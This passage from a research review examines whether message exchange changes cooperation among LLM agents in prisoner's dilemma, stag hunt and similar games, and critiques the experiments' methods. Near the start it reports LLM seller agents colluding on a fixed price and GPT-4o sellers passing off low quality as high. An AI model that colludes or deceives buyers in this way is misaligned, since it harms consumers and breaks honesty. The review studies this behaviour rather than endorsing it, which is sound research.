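Once sellers have settled on a price, they may no longer need to talk. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a similar market with seller chat and pressure from the chief executive. In all five sessions, every seller asked the same price, and they kept to it for ten more rounds after the researchers removed the pressure. Even sellers whose memory and chat had been erased matched the price, because they could read it in the public trading record. All the markets began with chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers needed to chat to reach that price.

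### An announcement experiment without results

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which sellers in an online market would announce their plans to each other. Before listing its products, each seller could tell the others that it planned to be truthful, to pass off low quality as high, or to sell high quality cheaply to build a reputation, or it could stay silent. The researchers would measure how often sellers did what they had announced and whether they responded to each other. The paper includes the protocol and its predictions, but no results.

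One experiment compared two ways of keeping GPT-4o sellers honest. The first relied on buyers' ratings alone. The second also let sellers attach a warrant to a claim, which is a deposit the seller loses if a buyer proves the claim false. With warrants, fake high-quality sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, and both sellers' profits and buyers' gains rose. A warrant isn't cheap talk, because a false one can cost the seller money. A fake earns $6 and an honest high-quality sale earns $4, so with an $8 deposit, faking pays less on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1/4.

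One published comparison seems to bear on messages. With ratings alone, fake sales were much rarer in the runs where sellers could talk and had read a message about financial pressure (7 to 10 per run) than in the baseline (46 per run). But the paper is inconsistent about the baseline, describing seller messages as absent in one place and active in another. Even if they were absent, the other runs added both the chat and the pressure message, so the drop can't be attributed to talk.

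The planned experiment would also need a change to test collusion. Buyers can afford everything on offer, so one seller's choices never affect another's sales, and sellers gain nothing by coordinating. Lei and colleagues plan a second version in which buyers have less to spend.

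## Is it the content of the message that changes play?

A comparison with silent games changes several things at once. An agent that can exchange messages reads what its partner wrote, writes something itself, and has more text in its prompt when it chooses. Any of these could raise cooperation:

- The partner's message may inform the agent. In that case, irrelevant text in its place should have no effect.
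- Writing a message may make the agent think about the game or bind it to what it has said. The effect should then survive even if the partner's message never arrives.
- Any added text may shift the choice, since a language model picks its next word from everything before it. Irrelevant text should then work about as well as a real message.

Messages are often informative. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, honest agents' messages predicted their next actions fairly well, but that doesn't show that their partners used the information. Two research groups have used placebo messages, which are text or numbers without strategic meaning, to study how receivers respond.

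### What messages changed in four small models

Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 pairs of agents through ten-round games of prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt and harmony. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six framings: neutral, business, environmental policy, a close friendship, a work team and diplomacy. Their main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changes its action from the round before. Messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised the share of cooperative choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

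| Model | Switching, all games (silent → messages) | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% → 11% | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% → 18% | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% → 17% | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% → 29% | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% |

Qwen and Granite account for about 79% of the rise in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and nearly all of the rise in the stag hunt and harmony games. In silent games, about 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their action every round.

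An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates half the time in any game, so its 50% cooperation rate is little evidence of how willing it is to cooperate. Qwen alternated even in the harmony game, where cooperating always earns more points, and averaged 2.4 points a round when 5 were available.

Random choice can't explain this, because an agent that cooperates with probability p in each round, regardless of its earlier moves, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Reciprocity doesn't explain it either. In most of the harmony pairs that alternated throughout, both agents cooperated in one round and both defected in the next, whereas two tit-for-tat players who had both cooperated would keep cooperating.

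Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating one's last answer would produce this pattern. The agents had to answer with only "A" or "B", so without messages, an agent's replies form a string of single letters. With messages, a sentence separates each letter from the next, which might be enough to break the habit whatever the sentence says. The researchers always labelled cooperation "A" and listed it first, and they didn't rerun the games with the labels swapped.

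Agents switched significantly less with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. There was no clear change in 20 combinations, and agents switched more in the other five. All five involved Gemma or Falcon agents in the friendship or team framing.

Two of the researchers, Lorè and Heydari, had already seen the instability in an earlier paper, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), which tested the same four models in the prisoner's dilemma only. They averaged cooperation across all agents in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages and measured how far the averages deviated from it. Messages significantly reduced this deviation in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing and significantly increased it in none.

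That measure can miss alternation. If half the agents cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, the average stays at 50% and the deviation is zero. The later paper avoids this problem by counting each agent's switches.

The earlier paper also rules out sampling noise as the cause. When the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, silent Qwen agents in five of the six framings and silent Granite agents in all six had a deviation of 0.52, about what a population alternating in unison would produce. Messages reduced the deviation to zero in nine of these eleven cases and close to zero in the other two. In the "social" framing, however, messages made Falcon and Gemma unstable, though both had been perfectly steady in silence.

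Even when agents could send only one word, the deviation fell significantly in five of six framings for both Qwen and Granite, but in none for Falcon. In random networks of 50 agents, though, one-word messages made Qwen and Gemma slightly less steady than they were with no messages.

### Replaying the same choice with different text

To isolate the effect of the latest message, Lorè and colleagues took 20 finished games from the condition with messages for each combination of model, game and framing. They gave the models all 38,400 decisions from these games again, keeping the instructions and earlier rounds but changing the text just before the choice. They then recorded the probability the models gave each action.

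If an agent cooperates with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that its two actions differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The squared term measures drift, the change in the agent's preference between rounds, and the other two measure its indecision within each round. An agent that stays at 0.9 has an expected switching rate of 18%, compared with 50% for one that stays at 0.5 and 82% for one that moves from 0.9 to 0.1.

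The table shows how many percentage points each text took off expected switching, compared with deleting the latest message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
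| Agent's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irrelevant text was a string of plain facts beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." In Qwen, it had more than half the effect of a real message. Both made Qwen more decided within each round (by 6.4 points for the irrelevant text and 8.7 for the real message), but the real message reduced drift by 4.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the irrelevant text.

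Qwen also responded to who seemed to be speaking. It switched more often when the same plain facts were labeled as coming from its partner, and a real message had only about a third of its effect when it was labeled as written by Qwen.

However, Qwen's own message, shown under its partner's label, worked just as well as the partner's actual message. This counts against Qwen learning something about this particular partner, and suggests that any sensible sentence about the game would have the same effect. The two messages may also have been similar, because both agents were copies of one model and the prompt forbade them to disclose their actions.

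In Falcon, real messages and irrelevant text had about the same effect, which favours the explanation that added text changes play whatever it says. In Gemma and Granite, keeping or deleting the partner's message made almost no difference. The message did give both models firmer preferences within each round, but those preferences drifted more between rounds.

Lorè and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between the partner's message and a placebo, which is irrelevant text under the partner's label. Cooperation is higher with the real message in every model, by 21.1 points in Qwen and 10.2 in Granite. But much of this gap, and all of it in Granite, exists because the placebo lowers cooperation. The placebo is not neutral, because a partner that answers a question about strategy with facts about the sky is behaving strangely.

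The replay also accounts for only a small part of the effect in the full games, where messages reduced switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite. The agents' earlier messages stayed in the record even when the researchers deleted the latest one, so the replay can't measure the effect of the whole conversation. It also measures steadiness rather than cooperation, so an agent that settles on defecting every round scores as well as one that settles on cooperating.

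### Friendly and selfish sentences

A second replay tested content more cleanly by comparing two sentences of similar length that both carried the partner's label. In one, the partner intends to "pursue the mutually beneficial outcome", and in the other to "prioritize my own highest possible score". The researchers paired each sentence with a record showing that the partner had just cooperated or just defected. The table shows how many percentage points higher expected switching was with the selfish sentence than with the friendly one.

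| Partner's last action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3.2 | 39.8 | 11.9 | 19.9 |
| Defected | −3.6 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −12.7 |

All four models responded to what the sentence said, but how they responded depended on what the partner had just done. Gemma and Granite were less steady when a selfish sentence followed cooperation or a friendly one followed defection. Falcon became far less steady when a partner that had just cooperated announced selfish intentions, even though the agents' own messages had affected it no more than irrelevant text. Those messages may have been too vague to have that effect.

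The models may be reacting to the tone of the sentence more than to what it implies about the partner's next move. In harmony, a player who wants the highest possible score should cooperate whichever sentence it reads. Yet the combined effect (half the gap between the two rows) was about as large in harmony as in the prisoner's dilemma for Falcon (19.5 and 20.5 points) and slightly larger for Granite (17.8 and 14.8). For Gemma it was smaller in harmony (13.7 and 20.5) but still substantial. Qwen responded most to real messages but least to this contrast, with a combined effect of 3.4 points over all games.

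### Removing part of the model's internal response

Lorè and colleagues also looked for the effect of these sentences inside Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers. At every second layer, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt separately for the friendly and selfish sentences, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in activation space that separates the two sentences. They then had agents play new prisoner's dilemma games with messages, and removed the part of the activations along this direction whenever an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote a message.

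Removing the direction had no significant effect on switching at any tested layer up to layer 18, but it increased switching in both models at layers 20, 22 and 24. The largest effect in Qwen was at layer 22, where switching rose from 6% to 70%. Qwen still made each choice with high confidence, equivalent on average to giving one action a probability of about 97%, so it was alternating between actions much as it had without messages.

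Lorè and colleagues did not run games in which they removed a random direction of the same kind, so they can't rule out that removing other directions at these layers would disturb play just as much. They acknowledge this, and conclude only that the models' behaviour over a whole game is sensitive to this component. In a separate test, they added directions instead of removing them. From about layer 18, the learned direction shifted the choice between A and B more than a random one did.

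They also point out that the two sentences differ in both meaning and the action they favour. The direction may therefore represent a leaning towards "A" rather than an understanding of the message. Any influence on the choice would have to act through such a leaning.

### Numbers in place of words

Buscemi and colleagues included placebos in the experiment with cooperative and selfish personas described earlier. Besides silence and natural language, they used messages of ten numbers, in decimal or hexadecimal form. In one condition, agents wrote the numbers as a message to the other player. In another, the researchers prompted agents only for a random sequence. In a third, a random number generator produced the sequences, which the program presented as the agents' messages.

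The numbers that agents write sometimes have meaning. When GPT-4o wrote decimal messages in the harmony game, 65% of its numbers were 5, the reward for joint cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and the selfish agent continued it and then defected.

The researchers tested whether an agent's action depended on the numbers it received, separately for each combination of model, game, pair of personas and number format. They reduced each message to its most frequent number and calculated the mutual information between that number and the receiver's action. Even unrelated data produce some mutual information by chance, so they compared the result with a permutation test:

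1. Keep all the actions as they are, but shuffle the messages so that each action goes with a message from a randomly chosen game.
2. Calculate the mutual information again.
3. Repeat this 300 times and count how often the shuffled data match or exceed the real result.

If fewer than about 5% of the shuffles produce a link between messages and choices at least as strong as the real one, the real link is stronger than chance would usually produce. In ten-round games, the researchers shuffled each agent's whole series of messages as a unit, because choices within one game resemble each other. The table shows how many combinations passed the test.

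| Source of the numbers | One-shot games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, as a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agent, as a random sequence | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three passes in each cell. The generator's numbers rarely repeat, which could have made a link harder to detect, so the researchers also ran a version of the one-shot test using the average of the ten numbers. The difference remained, with 28 of 117 combinations passing for agents' numbers and 3 of 53 for the generator's.

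The January 2026 version of the study covered only GPT-4o and had no such test. In it, Buscemi and colleagues argued that numbers matter strategically only when agents intend to communicate. The later one-shot results don't support this, because numbers that agents wrote as a "random" sequence passed about as often as numbers they wrote as a message.

The test may also find a link between messages and choices when the agents ignore the messages. In the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent in snowdrift, the cooperative agent sends a row of 3s and cooperates, while the selfish agent sends a row of 5s and defects. The agent that receives 5s therefore cooperates and the one that receives 3s defects, even if both are only following their personas. The test pools the choices of both agents, and the published procedure doesn't mention keeping the two roles apart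 when shuffling. If the shuffle mixes the roles, some cooperative-selfish pairs would pass the test for this reason alone.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that in one-shot games the received message is the only input that varies between runs. But each agent also sees its own message before acting, and the second agent writes its message after reading the first one's. If the first agent's action follows the numbers in its own message and the second agent copies those numbers, the test would show a link between the first agent's action and the numbers it received. The test therefore can't distinguish the influence of the partner's message from that of the agent's own.

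### When random numbers still changed cooperation

Although the injected numbers passed none of the one-shot tests, they changed how often some agents cooperated. Pairs of cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated 59% of the time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they saw injected numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. In the last round of the repeated snowdrift game, mixed pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 33% of the time with injected numbers, compared with 8% when they exchanged language or decimal messages.

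These results are compatible with the permutation test, which checks whether different numbers lead to different actions. If Mistral Large defects more often whenever it sees a list of unexplained numbers, whatever they are, its average cooperation falls but its actions remain unrelated to the particular numbers. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that injected noise "leaves decisions untouched", but the test doesn't support a claim that broad.

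In the one-shot stag hunt, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated 52% of the time in silence but only 35% with either free conversation or decimal messages. Cooperation did not drop this way when the messages were numbers from a random-number generator or numbers that agents wrote as a random sequence. Agents were told to stay in character in both conditions where cooperation fell, but not in the silent or random-number conditions. The drop could therefore come from that instruction and not from anything the agents told each other.

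### Which explanation fits which model

The evidence supports a mix of explanations for Qwen. Irrelevant text steadied its choices and a sensible sentence under the partner's label steadied them more, but the partner's actual words had no further effect. Falcon's results with real messages fit the added-text explanation best, though Falcon reacted strongly to an explicit statement of selfish intent.

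Gemma and Granite clearly respond to content when the researchers write the sentence, but the latest real message had little net effect on either model. Granite's large drop in switching over full games must therefore come from something the replay did not change, such as earlier messages or the agent's own sentences between its answers.

Among the larger models, Mistral Large provides the clearest evidence that added text itself affects play, since random numbers alone disrupted its cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides similar evidence in repeated games, where even random numbers produced more cooperation than silence. DeepSeek-V3's cooperation fell with natural language but not with numbers, and the instruction to stay in character could again be the cause. GPT-4o's results don't distinguish the effect of message content from that of the prompt.

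The best evidence that an agent uses its partner's words would be that its choice changes when those words change. Liu and colleagues found something close to this in stag hunts where a program secretly reversed some agents' choices. When many reports were false, the other agents' choices matched the false reports better than the hidden original choices. But those reports weren't strictly cheap talk, so the agents had more reason to follow them.

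A better placebo would be a real message from a different game, which sounds normal but has nothing to do with the current partner. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses this method outside games, with models that pass each other internal data instead of words. For one small model working on maths problems, messages had almost no overall effect because the effect of their content cancelled out the effect of receiving any message at all. The near-zero results for Gemma and Granite could also come from two effects cancelling out.

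Neither Lorè and colleagues nor Buscemi and colleagues had agents write messages that nobody received, which would test whether writing alone makes an agent more cooperative. The replay shows only that rereading its own latest message has little effect on any of the four small models, and writing that message may already have influenced the agent.

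## Could the baseline, the prompt or the choice of models explain the gain?

The gain from messages depends partly on how often agents cooperate without them. Suppose messages multiply the odds of cooperation (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by 2.7. An agent that cooperates half the time without messages would then cooperate 73% of the time with them, a gain of 23 percentage points. The same messages would raise a rate of 90% only to 96%, and a rate of 2% only to 5%.

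A baseline of 0%, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, therefore leaves the most room for a gain, and one near 100% leaves almost none. A trivial change to the prompt can move a model most of the way between these extremes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages. Each copy had a persona that maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this persona was written as a paragraph, but 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. Messages could therefore add at most 1.8 points with the paragraph and up to 77 with the list.

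### The same game in different words

Ye and colleagues audited four models, with 30 games per condition. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, list or table, and showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. They described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Differences in brackets were not statistically significant.

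| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Display of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | (9.0) | (13.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | (1.0) |

An earlier position paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports a 76-point change for GPT-5.2. It uses the same simulation settings, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Unlike the later study, it also doesn't correct its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

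Not all of the versions are equivalent. The risk version describes cooperation as safer than defection, but cooperating can earn 0 points, while defecting always earns at least 1. The persona formats are closer to a pure change of layout, and they had the largest effects.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff by the same positive number, which should in theory have no effect. It leaves each player's best choice unchanged, and in a repeated game the number cancels out of the threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P). The researchers used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 silent games of ten rounds between copies of the same model. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers.

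| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The average over all five models varied by only 15 points, because some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew while others cooperated less. The average can therefore look stable even when individual models change their behavior.

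The effect of the persona instructions also depended on the payoff multiplier. When every payoff was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Qwen and Grok did so at every multiplier, and Qwen's gap was 68 points at the larger ones. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause. It may be the prompt's story about a criminal interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. Buscemi and colleagues used the same software in their experiment with messages in three languages, so their persona results could have the same problem.

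Neither team let agents exchange messages, so their results show how unstable baselines are but not how much the effect of messages varies. A change in wording that raises cooperation equally with and without messages would not change the gain. It would distort the gain if it appeared in only one of the two conditions or pushed the baseline close to 0% or 100%.

### Does play between two models amplify these differences?

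Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that plays tit-for-tat. The table shows the effect of the persona's format, in percentage points, when the model played these programs (averaged over the four) and when it played a copy of itself.

| Change of format | Partner | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
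|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | Programs | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Paragraph to list | Copy | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Paragraph to table | Programs | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Paragraph to table | Copy | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

Playing a copy of itself increased the effect of the list in three models and reduced it in DeepSeek. Playing a copy also reduced the effect of the table in GPT-5.2 and Claude. Playing a copy should amplify effects somewhat, because both players then get the new format and each can respond to the other's defections.

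However, the results for GPT-5.2 suggest that interaction isn't the only cause. In the position paper, when playing against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so a gap of 2.00 means the paragraph agents always cooperated and the table agents always defected, including in the first round. Yet in the later study, pairs of table agents cooperated about 97% of the time, so most of them must have cooperated in the first round. No agent has seen its partner act before that round, so something else must have differed between the two kinds of game, perhaps the wording of the prompts. For example, the published history templates use "Opponent" for the other player in one kind of game and "Other agent" in the other.

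### When the effect of messages depends on the language

In their three-language experiment, Buscemi and colleagues did test whether wording changes the effect of messages. They ran each of 432 combinations of model, language, payoffs, personas, game length and messaging ten times. Messages reduced Llama 4 Maverick's penalties in Arabic and increased them in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o's rose slightly in all three languages. Pairs with a selfish agent tended to do worse, especially when they exchanged messages in English or Vietnamese, but in Arabic the personas made little difference.

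Language may not be the cause of these differences. Han and colleagues report that the software's Arabic template lists penalties but tells agents to maximise a reward. If Buscemi and colleagues used that template, their Arabic agents had contradictory instructions. Message length could also matter, because irrelevant text alone can make some models' choices more stable. In repeated games, Llama's messages averaged 562–597 characters in Arabic and 704–723 in Vietnamese.

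The researchers also ran the battle of the sexes, in which two players earn 10 and 7 points if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't, but each prefers a different option. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's agents improved their coordination more without messages than with them, even though talking should help players settle on an option. The coordination of Llama's agents improved slightly without messages and declined slightly with them. This experiment had a third as many games and wide confidence intervals. Still, the study's conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is broader than its results support, given GPT-4o's results.

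### What else changes when agents can talk

Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents in the silent condition of their prisoner's dilemma that communication was impossible. Agents in the other condition could send messages, but they also saw the payoffs and history a second time, in a prompt that invited them to think privately before writing. The published prompts don't show an agent its own earlier messages, so this extra thinking could affect later choices only through its effect on the partner.

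The timing of the messages may have confused the agents. The partner read each message a round late, with no label showing when it was written, although the instructions had players send messages before choosing their actions. A partner that read "I'm playing Defect this round" could therefore mistake a statement about the last round for one about the current round. This would make messages less useful, so the experiment may understate how much well-timed messages can help.

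An invitation to talk may also work as a hint. Experimental economists use the term "demand effect" for cases where participants guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly. An agent told that it can send messages may infer that the experiment is about cooperation and that cooperating is the desired answer. It could then cooperate more without learning anything from its partner.

No study described here measures demand effects directly, but several results suggest how large they could be. Ye and colleagues' moral wording, which makes one action sound plainly better, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard wording, but Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 0.8. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, switching between two sets of prompts changed the success rate by 30 points, even when everyone saw every message. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and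 Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which models gave away more money when they read that a third party would observe them. Being watched is also an ordinary reason to be generous, so that result doesn't clearly show a demand effect.

Hints can also discourage cooperation. In their prompt, Madmoun and Lahlou ask agents whether what the others say might be a trick, which could make a sincere promise less effective.

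### Standards from experimental economics

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 published experiments on language models with the standards for experiments on people. These standards include neutral wording, no deception, clear incentives, comprehension questions and minimal demand effects. The experiments differed widely. Six gave the models no hypothetical payment, nearly all left out comprehension questions, and only four reported how many answers were unusable.

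Unreadable replies can bias a comparison between games with and without messages. Ye and colleagues and Han and colleagues both record a defection if a model's reply is still unreadable after one or two retries. This rule is cautious in a game without messages, but if agents that exchange messages write longer, less orderly replies, it would lower measured cooperation only in the games with messages.

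Wang and colleagues also ran their own tests, in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models divided money, contributed to a public good and chose how much risk to take. Asking the models to pick from 21 options instead of naming a number significantly changed their answers in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Adding a persona did so in 36% of tests. The researchers recommend leaving out personas unless the research question requires them, letting models answer freely where possible, and reporting unusable answers. The tests covered only individual decisions, so they don't show how answer format or personas affect conversations.

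### Copies and repeated runs

In the same tests, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 runs of one game and was willing to accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs of another. Copies of a model this consistent can agree without talking. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same wording of a prompt, and hunts stag under half of all wordings. Four copies then all hunt stag under half of the wordings. Four different models that each hunt stag half the time, independently of one another, all hunt stag only 6% of the time. Messages could therefore increase cooperation far more in the mixed group, even though the individual agents are equally willing to cooperate.

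Identical answers also limit what repetition can prove. A hundred runs of one prompt can establish almost perfectly how GPT-4o responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond if the prompt were reworded. The usual significance tests account only for variation between runs.

A related mistake is to count every choice in a repeated game as separate evidence. If a game contains m choices with an average correlation of r between them, N choices carry about as much information as

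N/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A hundred ten-round games between two agents produce 2,000 choices, with m = 20. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 190 independent choices. Han and colleagues allowed for this by treating each pair of agents as a unit, and Ye and colleagues by treating each game as one.

### Textbook games and the choice of outcome

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. In earlier experiments, models cooperated consistently in classic games, probably because the games were familiar from training. Buscemi and colleagues gave their agents personas partly for this reason. The training text might also include the finding that people tend to cooperate more after talking, and a model could reproduce that pattern whatever its partner writes.

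A model could still recognize the game without its name, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are familiar. In Ye and colleagues' audit, only the standard description names the prisoner's dilemma, but the other two also describe the actions differently, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the name. A better test would use an unfamiliar story and unusual payoffs, with and without messages.

The same change in behaviour can also look larger or smaller depending on which outcome is measured. If messages raise each agent's chance of hunting stag from 50% to 90%, individual cooperation rises by 40 points. If a successful hunt needs four agents who choose independently, the success rate rises by 59 points, from 6.3% to 65.6%. Payoffs can fall while cooperation rises, as they did in the orchard game when too many agents cleaned at once.

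### Which models the evidence covers

The main comparisons between messages and silence used the following models:

- **Madmoun and Lahlou:** Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview.
- **Lorè and colleagues:** Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B.
- **Buscemi and colleagues, in two studies:** GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.
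- **Tirapongprasert and colleagues:** Gemma-3-12B.
- **Piatti and colleagues:** GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B.
- **Seyedin and colleagues:** six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's bargaining games. Erdogan and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but they varied what the agents knew, not whether the agents could talk.

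Results from this group of models may not carry over to newer ones. GPT-4o, which appears in three of the six entries, was far more cooperative than newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games without messages, so newer models start from a lower baseline. The small models are also unusual, because much of their gain came from two models that alternated between actions when there were no messages.

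### An experiment that would separate the causes

Suppose researchers use the two-player stag hunt from Ann and Ben's table and play it once, so that an agent can't react to its partner's earlier choices. The partner is always a different model, which prevents copies from agreeing by default. Before choosing, an agent may have two steps:

1. **Writing.** The agent writes about 50 words on the game, either as a message to its partner or as a private note.
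2. **Reading.** The agent reads about 50 words, either its partner's message or a placebo, which is a real message from an unrelated game.

Apart from these steps, the prompt is identical in every condition except an ordinary silent one, where the researchers tell the agents that communication is impossible. In the other conditions, they tell the agents that players may write messages, that the program delivers only some of them, and that a message on the screen may come from another game. This is true, so the researchers don't have to deceive the agents. The percentages below are invented.

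| Condition | Writes | Reads | Hunts stag (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary silence | Nothing | Nothing | 30% |
| Silence with the common prompt | Nothing | Nothing | 38% |
| Note only | Private note | Nothing | 46% |
| Note and placebo | Private note | Placebo | 44% |
| Sending only | Message | Placebo | 49% |
| Receiving only | Private note | Partner's message | 60% |
| Full exchange | Message | Partner's message | 71% |

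The usual comparison, between full exchange and ordinary silence, would credit messages with a gain of 41 points. The other conditions divide it up.

| Possible cause | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that messages are possible | 38 − 30 | 8 |
| Reasoning in writing | 46 − 38 | 8 |
| Having extra text in the prompt | 44 − 46 | −2 |
| Writing to the partner instead of privately | 49 − 44 | 5 |
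| Reading the partner's message instead of the placebo | 60 − 44 | 16 |
| Extra gain from both sending and receiving | 71 − 49 − 60 + 44 | 6 |
| **Total** | 71 − 30 | **41** |

In this example, real messages account for 27 of the 41 points. The other 14 come from the hint in the prompt, the chance to reason and the added text. If sending messages had an effect but receiving them did not, the agents would be influencing themselves. If the note alone produced most of the gain, a private reasoning step would raise cooperation nearly as much as a conversation.

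Detecting the smaller effects takes many games. With n independent games per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the last effect in the table is about 1.96/√n. At 100 games per condition, the margin is about 20 points either way, so a real effect of 6 points would usually go undetected. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes about 1,070 games per condition.

The games shouldn't all use one prompt. The researchers could write 50 versions with different stories, payoff units, persona formats and action labels, and run each about 22 times in every condition. They would then calculate the effects within each version and treat the version, not the game, as the unit of analysis. If reading the partner's message added 16 points on average but anything from −10 to 40 in individual versions, the average would poorly predict the effect under a new prompt.

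## How do these results compare with those of human players?

People cooperate more when they can talk to each other. David Sally showed this in a 1995 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of experiments from 1958 to 1992. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates and found an average effect of d = 1.01, which means that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher when people could communicate. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.

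Multiplying d by π/√3 gives the approximate change in the log odds of cooperating. The table applies this conversion to players who would cooperate half the time without talk.

| Form of talk | d | Odds of cooperating multiplied by | Cooperation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forms | 1.01 | 6.2 | 86% |
| Face to face | 1.21 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | 2.3 | 70% |

Models exchange text, so human experiments with written messages are the fairest comparison. Lorè and colleagues found a gain of 18 to 23 points in four small models, close to the 20 points in the last row. But most of that gain came from two models that had alternated between actions without messages, and messages help people in a different way.

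Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, pooled 2,340 cooperation rates from 229,528 people who played prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Of the nine features they examined, sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. Paying players made no clear difference, so the lack of real money in the model experiments may matter less than it seems. A bigger difference is that researchers often tell models to care only about their own score, whereas people bring their own motives.

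### Which games benefit most

In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues reported that pairs playing a game with the structure of a stag hunt reached the better equilibrium more reliably when both players sent a message than when only one did. When only one player says "stag", that player still doesn't know whether the other believes the message. Madmoun and Lahlou's agents each sent a word that all the others saw, so their large gain in the stag hunt matches the human result for two-way messages.

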